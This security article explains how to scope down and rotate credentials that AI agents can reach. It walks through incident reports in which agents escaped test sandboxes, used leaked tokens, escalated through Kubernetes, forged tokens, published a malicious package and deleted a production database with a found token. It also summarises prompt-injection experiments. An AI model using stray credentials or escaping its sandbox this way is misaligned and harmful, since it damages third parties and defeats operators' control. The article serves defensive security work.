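# Scoping down and rotating the credentials that AI agents can reach through CI/CD, data pipelines and third-party integrations

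## Credentials, AI agents and the three places where they meet

Scoping down and rotating credentials are long-established computer security practices that limit the damage a program, or anyone who takes over its access, can do. A credential is anything a program presents to prove that it may act, such as a password, key, token or certificate. Scoping a credential down means reducing the actions and data it permits. Rotating it means replacing it with a new one and disabling the old one. AI agents have made both practices more pressing because an agent chooses its own steps and can use any credential it finds, including ones its task doesn't require.

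The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word more narrowly. Most definitions in its glossary entry for *credential* describe a record that binds an identity to something its owner holds and controls, such as a smart card. The broader sense is more useful here because many of the keys an agent might find are not tied to an identity.

### One API call

Programs often use credentials to call an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. Many APIs use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without knowing its password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how a call works when the credential is a bearer token.

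Suppose a program needs to read a project's list of open bugs. The project's owner approves, and the program exchanges that approval for an access token at an authorization server, which issues tokens. In Jones and Hardt's sample reply, the program receives the access token, which is a short string of random-looking characters, along with the word "Bearer", a lifetime of 3,600 seconds and a refresh token. The program then sends the access token in a header line of its request to the server that holds the bug list. That server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired or been revoked, and covers the request. It returns error code 401 if the token has expired or been revoked, 403 if the token is valid but does not permit the action, and the bug list otherwise.

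Nothing in that sequence establishes who sent the request. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, so a copy from a log file works as well as the original. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post by two NIST identity specialists, makes the same point about plain API keys and adds that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, text notes and logs. Agents routinely read such files.

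*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, recommends sender-constrained tokens, which a server accepts only if the sender also proves that it holds a separate secret. A copied token is therefore useless by itself. The protection is weaker against an agent running on the machine that holds both.

### Scope, reach and lifetime

The scope of a credential is the set of actions and resources it permits. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise restricting each access token to the minimum its use requires. They recommend limiting it to a single server where possible, and to particular resources and actions on that server. The server has to check every request against those limits and refuse any that exceed them.

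A credential's reach is wider than its scope. Reach is everything a holder can do with the credential, including through other credentials it lets them read or create. For example, a token that can read only one folder of configuration files has a small scope, but if one of those files contains the password to the customer database, the token's reach includes that database.

Issuing credentials have the greatest reach because they can create, sign or read other credentials. Examples include token-signing keys and cluster administrator accounts. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, describe an attack in which intruders held a cloud vendor's stolen signing key. The key was meant to work only in the vendor's commercial environment, but the vendor's systems failed to enforce that scope because of faulty checks, so tokens signed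 with the key also opened government mailboxes. The intruders took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency.

Credentials also differ in lifetime. A static credential stays valid for months or years, or until someone changes it. A short-lived credential serves one job or session and expires by itself, usually within minutes or hours; Jones and Hardt recommend an hour or less for bearer tokens. When an access token expires, a program can exchange its refresh token for a new access token, so a thief who copies both may keep access for much longer than the access token's stated lifetime.

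### Rotation and revocation

Rotation replaces a credential with a new one and disables the old one. Revocation disables a credential before it expires. *The art of protecting secrets*, a primer by the security vendor GitGuardian, lists this difference first among its eight concepts.

A nightly job logs in to a database with a password that the team rotates on the first of every month, even when nobody suspects a leak. They create a new password, move the job over to it, and disable the old one once the job has run without trouble, so no work stops. On the tenth, an engineer finds the current password in a log that outside contractors can read. The team revokes the password by disabling it at once, although that night's job will fail until they supply another. If they had created a new password but left the old one enabled, they would have neither rotated nor revoked it, and the contractors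 could still log in.

Credentials that expire still need a way to be revoked. A thief may be able to use a stolen credential with a one-year expiry for a year if its owner can't cut it off, according to *rules of credentials (thread)*, written from inside Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The thread also expresses caution about very short lifetimes, because a system that misses its renewal deadline stops working, but accepts that they can be made to work and says AWS uses them.

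Revocation also has gaps. Some tokens contain everything the receiving server needs, signed by the issuer, so the server never checks back with the issuer. In draft guidance, Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that this design suits systems handling large volumes of API calls but limits revocation. NIST (2026) released the final guidance in September. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations. Ending the task may leave a token valid in another service, and revoking the token does not stop work already under way.

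### What an AI agent is, and how to judge its permissions

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents as hybrid systems that combine ordinary software with AI models. Typically, a large language model receives a task, plans the steps and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions that search, read files, send emails or run commands. An agent can choose its steps as it goes, based on what it reads, while conventional software mostly follows a sequence its developers wrote in advance.

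OpenAI illustrates the difference with invoices. Payment software stops when a case falls outside its rules, and an employee who notices an unusual commitment asks someone. An agent might notice that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, infer that invoices cannot go through without it, and try to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's payment limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

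A reviewer can read a fixed script and list the calls it will make. If the script's credential also permits deleting the database, that extra permission mostly goes unused until someone steals the credential or alters the script. An agent's calls can't be listed this way because it may use any extra permission when looking for a way forward, so the reviewer has to judge it by everything it could do. NIST expects agents to probe several paths to a goal, and warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find orphaned credentials, which have no owner, and gain more access through them.

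An agent's permissions also add up. In July 2026 Microsoft described an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they allow actions that no one authorised as a whole. Microsoft also described how agents end up with more access than they need. A team gives an agent a read-only role, the work grows to include fixing what the agent finds, and the team grants broader access than it intended and moves on.

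Governments are working on the problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies issued guidance that lists privilege escalation (gaining more access than anyone granted) among the risks (CISA, 2026).

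### Three ways an agent acts outside its task

An agent may pursue its goal in ways nobody approved, as with the subscription. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) reports a mild form of this in a small experiment with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In four runs out of ten, the agent used a shell, which can run any command, for a task that needed only reading and writing files.

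An agent may also follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or document it retrieves. Kim and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never interacts with the agent directly. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a file in the code repository contains instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. Goel's agent followed planted instructions in nine runs out of ten.

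An outsider's agent can also obtain the credential. This can happen even if the organisation's own agent behaved correctly, or if the organisation has no agent at all. If the credential is a bearer token, the server cannot distinguish the thief from the owner. This is one reason defenders plant honeytokens, decoy credentials that grant no access and trigger an alarm when used.

Goel's rates need some caution because they come from ten runs per scenario on one model, since superseded, and Goel designed the scenarios to expose weaknesses. They show that these failures occur readily in an unprotected set-up, but they don't measure how often they occur in a well-run one. In all ten runs of another scenario, the agent accessed secrets stored in its environment variables, which are settings that programs on a machine can read. That result depends least on the model's judgement because any command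 could read the secrets.

A narrower credential helps whether an agent is overeager, has been deceived by planted text, or belongs to a stranger who stole the credential, because the server refuses any request outside the credential's scope. If a coding agent's token can propose a change but not merge it into the main code, the merge fails in all three cases. Clearer instructions may restrain an overeager agent, and filters may catch some planted text, but neither stops a thief. This breadth is useful because an organisation hit by an intrusion like the one in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, may not know at first which case it faces.

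Narrowing a credential's scope cannot stop misuse within that scope. The subscription renewal would pass checks on both the vendor and the amount. For such cases, OpenAI recommends independent approval before any new commitment.

### Build systems, data pipelines and outside agents

Continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) is the automated system that builds, tests and releases software. When a developer submits a change to an online shop's code, the system starts a runner, the machine or container that runs the job. The runner fetches the code, tests it, packages it and puts the new version online. To do this, it typically holds a token for the code repository, a key for publishing packages and a cloud credential that can change the live shop. *Secrets rotation lifecycle*, a guide from the password-manager vendor Passwork, lists broad access to production systems as the risk of credentials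 kept in pipeline settings.

An agent may work inside such a job, for instance to repair a failing test, or may only have permission to start jobs. The second arrangement is less safe than it looks because, as Goel points out, an agent confined to a sandbox can trigger a job that runs with production credentials and may then read tokens in the job's logs. One remedy is workload identity federation, in which the job presents a signed statement proving its identity and receives a short-lived credential in exchange, so nobody has to store a key.

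A data pipeline is a set of automated jobs that collect data from some systems, transform it and load it into others. A retailer's pipeline might copy the day's orders and customer reviews from the shop's database every night, clean them, and load them into a warehouse, the separate database that analysts query. The pipeline typically holds a password for the shop's database, a key for the cloud storage where it keeps files between steps, and the login for a warehouse account that can write tables. An agent might write the transformations or repair failed loads.

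Much of the data that passes through a pipeline comes from outsiders, so a customer review can contain instructions planted for an agent whose credentials give it access to far more than the reviews. Goel describes a similar case, in which an agent processes untrusted content in a container whose cloud credentials also give access to storage. Read access alone can be enough to cause harm in these cases, because disclosure, as OpenAI observes, cannot always be undone, while an overwritten table can be restored from a good backup.

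A third-party agent integration is an outside company's agent or connector that holds access to an organisation's accounts. For example, an employee might sign up for an assistant that summarises customer emails and files support tickets, and approve its connection to the mailbox and ticketing system. The outside company typically receives an access token and a refresh token for both, and keeps them on its own servers. The organisation cannot see how well the company guards these tokens, but it can often narrow or withdraw the approval. OpenAI likewise makes the platform that stores credentials responsible for protecting them, and the customer responsible for limiting and checking the access it grants. The customer needs to repeat that check because an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write.

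In all of these places, scoping down a credential limits what its holder can do. A credential broker does too, by attaching the credential to an agent's request so that the agent never sees the secret. Rotation limits how long a copied credential works. Even if the team replaces a key every hour, someone who copies it may have time to delete the warehouse if the key permits that. A key that can only read one harmless table exposes nothing else, though without rotation it exposes that table indefinitely. Rotation does little to restrain the organisation's own agent, because the agent receives the new credential with its next job.

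## What agents have done with credentials they found

The most detailed record of agents using credentials that nobody gave them comes from July 2026, when agents running OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. On 27 July it published a timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which reconstructs roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary at length. OpenAI later published a technical report on its side of the incident. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately. METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

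### From a test to another company's servers

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must find security flaws and write working attacks on them. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block high-risk hacking in its products. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks, carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but they could all reach Artifactory, a store from which they installed software packages. They left one another messages there, and from 8 July they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. According to Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents were involved.

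The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

The first credentials the agents used had already leaked. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed writing, and posted them for the other agents. In a statement published on 21 July and updated a week later, OpenAI (2026) also reported that agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. If the 14 users had chosen read-only tokens, the agents could not have uploaded anything with them. That would probably only have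 delayed the agents, since anyone can open a Hugging Face account.

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview them. Early on Saturday 11 July, a dataset uploaded by an agent made a processing worker return files from its own disk, including its environment variables. A filter blocked datasets that pointed to remote addresses, but not those that pointed to local files. That afternoon, agents used another flaw to run commands on a worker, and they eventually did so on 41 workers. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, lists 7,677 actions for 11 July, 44% of the total.

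### Seven credentials and what each opened

The worker's environment variables held cloud keys, tokens and the password to an internal database. The agents obtained them without running any code on the worker. *Every credential was a read* (2026), by the access-management vendor Delinea, offers a way to estimate this risk: a bug that lets an outsider read a program's files exposes at least every credential the program keeps there. A worker that converts strangers' files needs permission only to fetch the submitted file and save the result. If this worker's credentials had been limited to those tasks, the leak would have exposed only that access.

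A static password opened the internal database behind the dataset previews. The agents logged in with it at 19:59 on 11 July, about 15 hours after the worker's environment first leaked. Hugging Face found no writes in its audit log and no sign of bulk copying in its network records. A password that expired every hour would have stopped working by then, but the agents could already run commands on the workers and could have read its replacement. Limiting the database account to the records that the previews need would have protected the data better, because it would have restricted what the agents could read with any version of the password. The agents did not reach Hugging Face's main production database, which accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses. Two attempts to connect to it timed out.

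Hugging Face ran its workers on Kubernetes, which spreads programs across a cluster of machines. Each program runs in a pod, and each machine, called a node, hosts many pods. The cloud provider gives each node temporary credentials through a metadata service, which the pods could also query. The agents used this access to take a node's credentials and authenticate to the cluster as that node.

Those credentials had fairly narrow permissions, which limited what the agents could do in some cases. A GPT-5.6 agent using one set could read its own node and pod, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The cloud provider denied every call that would have changed something, although the agents had marked the destructive ones as dry runs. It also denied 84 operations against the credential store and cluster keys.

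A node can also request tokens for other programs, and the agents requested them for the storage driver, which attaches disks to pods. The driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents used this permission to start a pod with full access to the machine beneath it, took control of the node, and spread to eleven nodes. The driver's tokens lasted 24 hours, which gave no protection because the agents went from their first command on a worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

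Blocking pods from the metadata service would have cut this path at its start. Removing the driver's right to create pods, or having the cluster reject pods that ask for full access to their machine, would have cut it later. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* cautions against relying on a newer Kubernetes setting that limits which services a requested token will work with. That setting would very likely have let this request through, because almost every pod already uses the kind of token requested.

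That evening, the agents used their control of the node and the driver's tokens to read the cluster's stored secrets. A single read of one production object returned all 136 keys it held, and the agents took more keys beyond those. Hugging Face wrote of this read that "everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it." Encrypting the stored object made no difference, as trackr.live points out, because the cluster decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it. If each key had been in a separate object, readable only by the program that needed it, the agents would have had to steal each one separately.

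One of the 136 keys let new devices join the virtual private network (VPN) that connects Hugging Face's internal systems. The key carried a tag for CI automation, and the network's rules let any device with that tag reach the internal build systems. The agents used the key for 181 enrolments, mostly from a code-testing sandbox that they had taken over at another company's customer. Being on the VPN also got them past the network restrictions around Hugging Face's source code. They could not have enrolled the sandbox if the key had worked only once and only from the addresses of Hugging Face's own build machines.

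**The shared connector.** Another of the 136 keys belonged to an internal service that brokered access to Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face had given this service the same credential on many clusters and put it in the group with unlimited administrator rights. The agents used the credential to gain administrator access to two clusters within one second. Delinea adds that they reached most of the clusters set up this way. OpenAI describes the access more cautiously, saying the agents took an administrator-equivalent but read-only inventory of one cluster and then created pods in others. On either account, a separate credential for each cluster would have limited a stolen credential to one cluster, and a limited role would have reduced what the agents could do there.

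**The token-signing key.** The stored secrets included the private key Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, and the agents forged tokens with it. Delinea understood that the agents had used these tokens to read only their own private datasets, but OpenAI's report describes an agent using one to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

Scoping ordinary tokens more tightly does not help here, because whoever holds the signing key can create a new token with any scope. The remedy is to keep the key inside a service or hardware module that signs on request and never releases it. According to trackr.live, even this is incomplete if a compromised program can get anything signed. The signing service also has to check who each token is for, what it permits and how long it lasts.

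The GitHub App, an integration with its own permissions on the code-hosting site GitHub, could change code and open pull requests (proposals to merge a change) in a small subset of Hugging Face's internal repositories. The agents downloaded four private repositories. On 13 July they altered one on a separate branch and opened a draft pull request, which triggered an automatic build that sent a signal out over the network. The change was never merged or shipped, and Hugging Face says its rules on what build jobs may execute blocked malicious edits to the build scripts. A read-only app could not have opened the pull request, though it could still have copied the code. The noze summary of the timeline reports no unauthorised commits or branches, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, though the branch may have been gone by the time Hugging Face looked.

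### What the agents left alone and what Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications users host on the site), and its published packages and container images passed verification. It says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appear to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The customer records they read were operational data about search queries.

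The flaws were ordinary. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the forum user skybrian, reproduces the timeline's closing analysis, in which Hugging Face says that a capable human could have exploited the same weaknesses: unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. The agents added persistence, since most of their actions achieved nothing. By Delinea's count, the phases that moved through Hugging Face's internal systems took 271 actions, about 1.5% of the total.

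Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, blocked all pods from the metadata service and tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept. It shut down the connector to rebuild it and moved more programs to workload identity. It also replaced every credential its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and advised users to rotate their own tokens. Delinea sees the need to replace every credential as a consequence of using static, shared ones, because when one credential gives access to many systems, its owner cannot prove which of them an intruder did not enter.

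### A leftover key at OpenAI

OpenAI's own systems had a similar weakness, because it had given many agents the same Artifactory credential for installing packages. On 26 June, agents used that credential and a flaw in how Artifactory renews tokens to obtain an administrator token. OpenAI discovered the compromise on 5 July, after Artifactory had stopped working under load. It then rebuilt Artifactory and removed the shared credential from new jobs. On 13 July, agents broke into Artifactory through a different flaw and stole the key that signs its administrator tokens.

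Six days later, in a separate evaluation, agents running a different unreleased model found signing-key material and token-forging code that earlier agents had left in an area of Artifactory that anyone could read without logging in. They made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it because OpenAI had not yet detected the theft and the key was still valid. Replacing the key would have made the leftover material useless, which deleting the forged administrator accounts alone would not have done.

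During the same run, the agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters. They also took tokens belonging to the continuous integration platform and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Security teams are told to keep credentials in a secrets manager, which is safer than scattering them across configuration files. But if a single role can read everything in it, anyone who obtains that role's credentials can too. If the role had been limited to the secrets its job required, the agents could have read only a handful with it.

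Some of OpenAI's agents had also used exposed credentials earlier, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 13 May an agent in a training run could not find a protein database file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face with a leaked user token. On 26 May other agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a relay to the internet.

### Claude models and credentials

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth incident and analysed the first three in more depth. In each case, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards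 that Anthropic ships with its products.

In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security vendor's database. The model had also tried to use credentials for online payment processors. The weak point was a machine that installed a stranger's package while holding a database login, much as Hugging Face's worker had opened strangers' files while holding a database password. A credential limited to the machine's own work, or one that the database accepted only from a known address, would have been of little use to the model.

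Anthropic then looked for similar cases in roughly 481 million transcripts and found none as serious. It also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

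Early versions of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, also searched for credentials, according to the system card Anthropic published on the model's abilities and risks. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the findings. These versions searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials they had not been given for the task, which were for a messaging service, source control and Anthropic's own API. Anthropic attributed this to attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means rather than to a hidden goal. It did not see misbehaviour of the same severity in the final version, and its monitoring flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a million completions a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost a hundred attempts daily.

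### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to run reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, which is probably why some reports date the deletion to 25 April. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes the deletion as a single API call to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that it took nine seconds.

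A post on bubbles.town describes an AI agent that hit a credential mismatch while working in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for tests. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and it searched for a token that would let it. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it could also delete production volumes, and the hosting provider, Railway, asked for no confirmation. The agent deleted the volume along with the backups stored on it. Railway later helped recover the data and added safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

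The agent's request would have failed if the token had been limited to managing domains or to staging. Rotating the token would have made little difference, because the agent would have found the current one in the file. Most of the detail comes from the founder, who had lost his data and was angry with both vendors, but the reports are consistent about the token's permissions.

### Why start with build systems, pipelines and integrations

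An organisation with thousands of credentials has reason to start with build systems, data pipelines and third-party agent integrations, because they combine several conditions that made these incidents bad.

CI/CD systems, data pipelines and third-party integrations need credentials for every system they connect, so one compromised job can expose many systems. At Hugging Face, a compromised worker that produced dataset previews opened a path to source code, the VPN and several clusters. At OpenAI, an agent took build platform tokens, among other things, from a compromised machine.

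A build system takes in strangers' content when it downloads outside packages and runs proposed changes, just as a pipeline does when it loads customer reviews or an assistant does when it summarises emails. These jobs often can't serve their purpose without that content, which leaves the credentials as the thing to change.

Much of this work also runs unattended. Hugging Face's monitoring correctly linked the signals of the attack but failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team, and the attack's busiest day fell on a weekend. A limit on a credential works even when no one is available to respond.

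Third-party integrations add a further difficulty because another company holds the secret. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took dozens of API keys for outside services, and a break-in at an integration's vendor could expose its customers' tokens in the same way. But none of the incidents above involved a customer's token stolen from such a vendor. They are strong evidence about data pipelines and reasonable evidence about build systems, while the case for integrations here is an inference from who holds the secret.

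One objection is that developers' laptops hold similar secrets, and the PocketOS incident supports this. A coding agent on a developer's machine can often read saved cloud logins, configuration files and tokens from old projects, and it also reads web pages and packages written by strangers. A person may be watching, but the nine seconds in the PocketOS incident is too little time to intervene. The 14 leaked Hugging Face tokens also belonged to individual users rather than to a pipeline.

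This objection is strong for small companies. If the most powerful key in the business is in a developer's project folder, that key should come first, whatever the general ranking. For larger organisations the priority still seems right, because a build system or pipeline usually holds credentials for many people and keeps using them when nobody is there. Narrowing a credential at the service that issued it also limits what every copy can do, including the one on the laptop, so a weaker Railway token would have helped PocketOS more than a tidier folder.

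Another objection is that the worst cases come from evaluations with reduced safeguards and may not reflect ordinary use. OpenAI's preliminary experiments support this. The models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's coding product. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. Anthropic likewise considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to conduct a cyberattack.

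The July intrusion therefore helps show how far an agent can get with the credentials it finds, but it is a poor guide to how often a company's own agent will attack someone. The PocketOS incident also shows that a far milder failure, by an ordinary product on an ordinary task, can do damage when the token has broad permissions. That agent had met an obstacle, as had the agent that could not find its protein file and the agents given ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved. Similar obstacles, such as a failed login or a missing file, are routine in software work.

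The safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products also protect an organisation only from agents that run with those safeguards. When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whether the model behind it was a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Its clusters accepted the stolen connector credential regardless of which kind of model was using it.

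## Finding the credentials an agent can reach and ranking them by harm

A team can't narrow a credential without knowing that it exists and what it gives access to. PocketOS lost its database through a token in an unrelated file, and at Hugging Face one credential led to another. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) argues that most organisations cannot say what their AI systems can access. One reason is the number of machine identities, the accounts and tokens that belong to programs. The paper cites an estimate that they outnumber human identities by more than 80 to 1.

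A security team can list the credentials its agents can reach, then rank them by potential harm to decide which to work on first. For example, the security team at a hypothetical online retailer wants to know what its agents could do but has no such list.

### Start from the places where agents and strangers' content run

It is better to begin with entry points, meaning every process that runs an agent or handles content that outsiders can write. The retailer's secrets manager lists only the credentials that someone stored properly, so starting there would miss the rest. Processes that don't run an agent still count because they can leak credentials too. The Hugging Face workers that leaked their keys, for example, were ordinary converters.

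Teams easily overlook jobs that an agent can start but doesn't run inside, and people who can give an agent instructions. Goel describes a company assistant that works under its own broad credentials, so an employee can ask it for files they couldn't open directly. Anyone who takes over that employee's account can do the same. OpenAI advises including pilot projects as well as production agents, which is sensible because a pilot may run under its developer's own login.

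The team also needs to know where each agent's tools run, which may not be where its model runs. An agent whose model runs on a provider's servers can run commands on an employee's laptop, and so reach the credentials stored there.

The retailer has three entry points:

- The build job downloads outside packages and tests proposed changes to the shop's code. A coding agent inside it repairs failing tests. The job runs on the code host's machines.
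- The review pipeline loads customer reviews into the data warehouse every night, and an agent inside it cleans them. It runs in the retailer's cloud account, as the live shop does.
- The support assistant is an outside company's agent that summarises customers' emails.

### List what each process can read

The team should check for credentials from inside the running process, under the account it uses, because settings pages show what someone meant to grant, which may differ from what the process has. The team should record each credential's name and location but never its value, because a list of working passwords would be more dangerous than most of the individual credentials on it.

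Environment variables come first, since any command the agent's process runs can read them. Kim and colleagues found that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys there unencrypted.

The next places to look are configuration files, command history, saved logins and old project folders. Agents have added settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools. Of these, 88% need a credential, and 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, and according to *Agent Authenticator*, 2,117 of them were valid.

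Some platforms also mount secrets, placing them in a program's file system when it starts. By default, Kubernetes gives each pod a token for the cluster's API, so a pod that never calls that API may still hold a credential for it. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends switching that default off.

A file search won't find credentials served by the cloud metadata service, so the team has to test whether the process can query the service, as the pods at Hugging Face could. For a secret store, the team should record everything the process is allowed to read, which can be far more than the few secrets it normally fetches. The team should also check which logs the process can open, because a failed job may print its keys in an error message.

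Authorised apps come last. A search of the retailer's own machines may miss them because an outside company can hold their tokens, but the team can find them in the list of approved apps that each mailbox, code host or ticketing system keeps. This check matters because attackers can steal these tokens. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) reports the security firm Mandiant's finding that an attacker took over an active AI coding session and stole GitHub OAuth tokens. The attacker then spread Shai-Hulud, a family of self-copying malware that steals credentials.

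At the retailer, this search finds six credentials. The build job's environment variables contain a token for the code repository and a key for publishing a plug-in that partner shops install. The review pipeline has a login for the warehouse and a token for the secret store. The support assistant's vendor holds a token for the support mailbox and a key that posts to the staff chat.

### Follow each credential to the next

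Any of those six credentials may give access to a place where others are stored. So the team repeats the search with each credential, then with any new ones it finds, until a full round adds nothing. *TAC* (2023), a study of how people gain extra permissions in cloud accounts, automates the same idea. It represents users, roles and permissions as a graph and applies 219 templates, each describing a way one permission leads to another, until the graph stops changing.

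OpenSourceMalware's account of a Shai-Hulud attack lists typical steps from one credential to more secrets. A role in Amazon's cloud can open that cloud's secrets manager. A Kubernetes token can open the secrets in its namespace, a named division of a cluster. A token for Vault, a widely used secret store, can open entire sections of it.

A permission's name often doesn't make such steps clear. In Kubernetes, permission to list secrets also lets the holder read their contents. Permission to create pods in a namespace gives access to all its secrets, because a new pod can mount them or run under any service account there. The "get" permission on the part of the system that relays requests to nodes lets its holder run commands in every pod on a node, and the Kubernetes documentation warns that this permission is not read-only.

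The retailer's store token is labeled "read-only", and it can't change anything in the store, but it can read everything there. That includes the warehouse login and the publishing key, which the team already knew about. It also includes two credentials the team didn't know about: an administrator key for the cloud account and a token for the company that hosts the shop's database.

The mailbox token also gives access to the hosting token, because an engineer emailed the hosting token to the support address last year while asking for help with a failed restore, and the email is still there. Another round of searching finds no new credentials, so the list ends at eight.

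| Credential | Where an entry point finds it | What it permits | What else it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store token | Review pipeline | Reading every secret in the store | Administrator key, hosting token, publishing key, warehouse login |
| Administrator key | Secret store | Anything in the cloud account | Any credential it creates there |
| Publishing key | Build job, secret store | Releasing the plug-in | Nothing on this list |
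| Repository token | Build job | Changing the shop's code | Publishing key, by changing what the build job runs |
| Hosting token | Secret store, support mailbox | Deleting the shop's database and its backups | Nothing on this list |
| Mailbox token | Support assistant | Reading all support email | Hosting token |
| Warehouse login | Review pipeline, secret store | Reading all customer orders | Nothing on this list |
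| Chat key | Support assistant | Posting to the staff chat | Nothing on this list |

### Record the owner, purpose, scope, last use and expiry

Every credential needs an owner who can say what would break without it. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the Non-Human Identity Management Group, an industry body, wants a registry with an owner of record for every identity that an organisation issues to a program. OpenAI asks for a similar record for each agent, covering its accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Listing an owner as "unknown" is also useful, as with the retailer's hosting token, which nobody owns because the engineer who created it has left.

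Purpose and scope belong in separate columns so the team can see which permissions a credential has but doesn't need, and remove them. The PocketOS token could do far more than its purpose required. The team should get the scope from the service that issued the credential, since the credential's name may reflect only what its creator meant it to do.

The date of last use shows which credentials the team could delete, though a credential for a job that runs once a year can look abandoned for eleven months. A credential in daily use can also have permissions that go unused. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) calls these dormant permissions and treats reducing them as a goal in designing cloud access policies.

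For expiry, the team should record when access ends rather than when the current token expires, because a refresh token can extend access. The retailer's store token never expires. The team replaces the administrator key every 90 days, and the current key has 40 days left.

### What an inventory misses

The number of file locations that Shai-Hulud searches is a rough measure of how widely credentials spread. GitGuardian (2026) analysed a version that appeared on 4 August 2026 in npm, the main public repository for JavaScript packages, and reportedly reached more than 800 packages within 15 hours. That version searches 469 locations, up from 189 in the version whose source code the attackers published in May.

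Of the 469 locations, 290 are for Linux, 129 for macOS and 50 for Windows, so no single machine has them all, and many of the locations that apply to a given machine will be empty. The total is therefore a count of the places a careful attacker considers worth checking. The additions include the settings of AI agents such as Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, along with build software and cloud tools. If it has enough privileges on Linux, the malware also searches every user's files.

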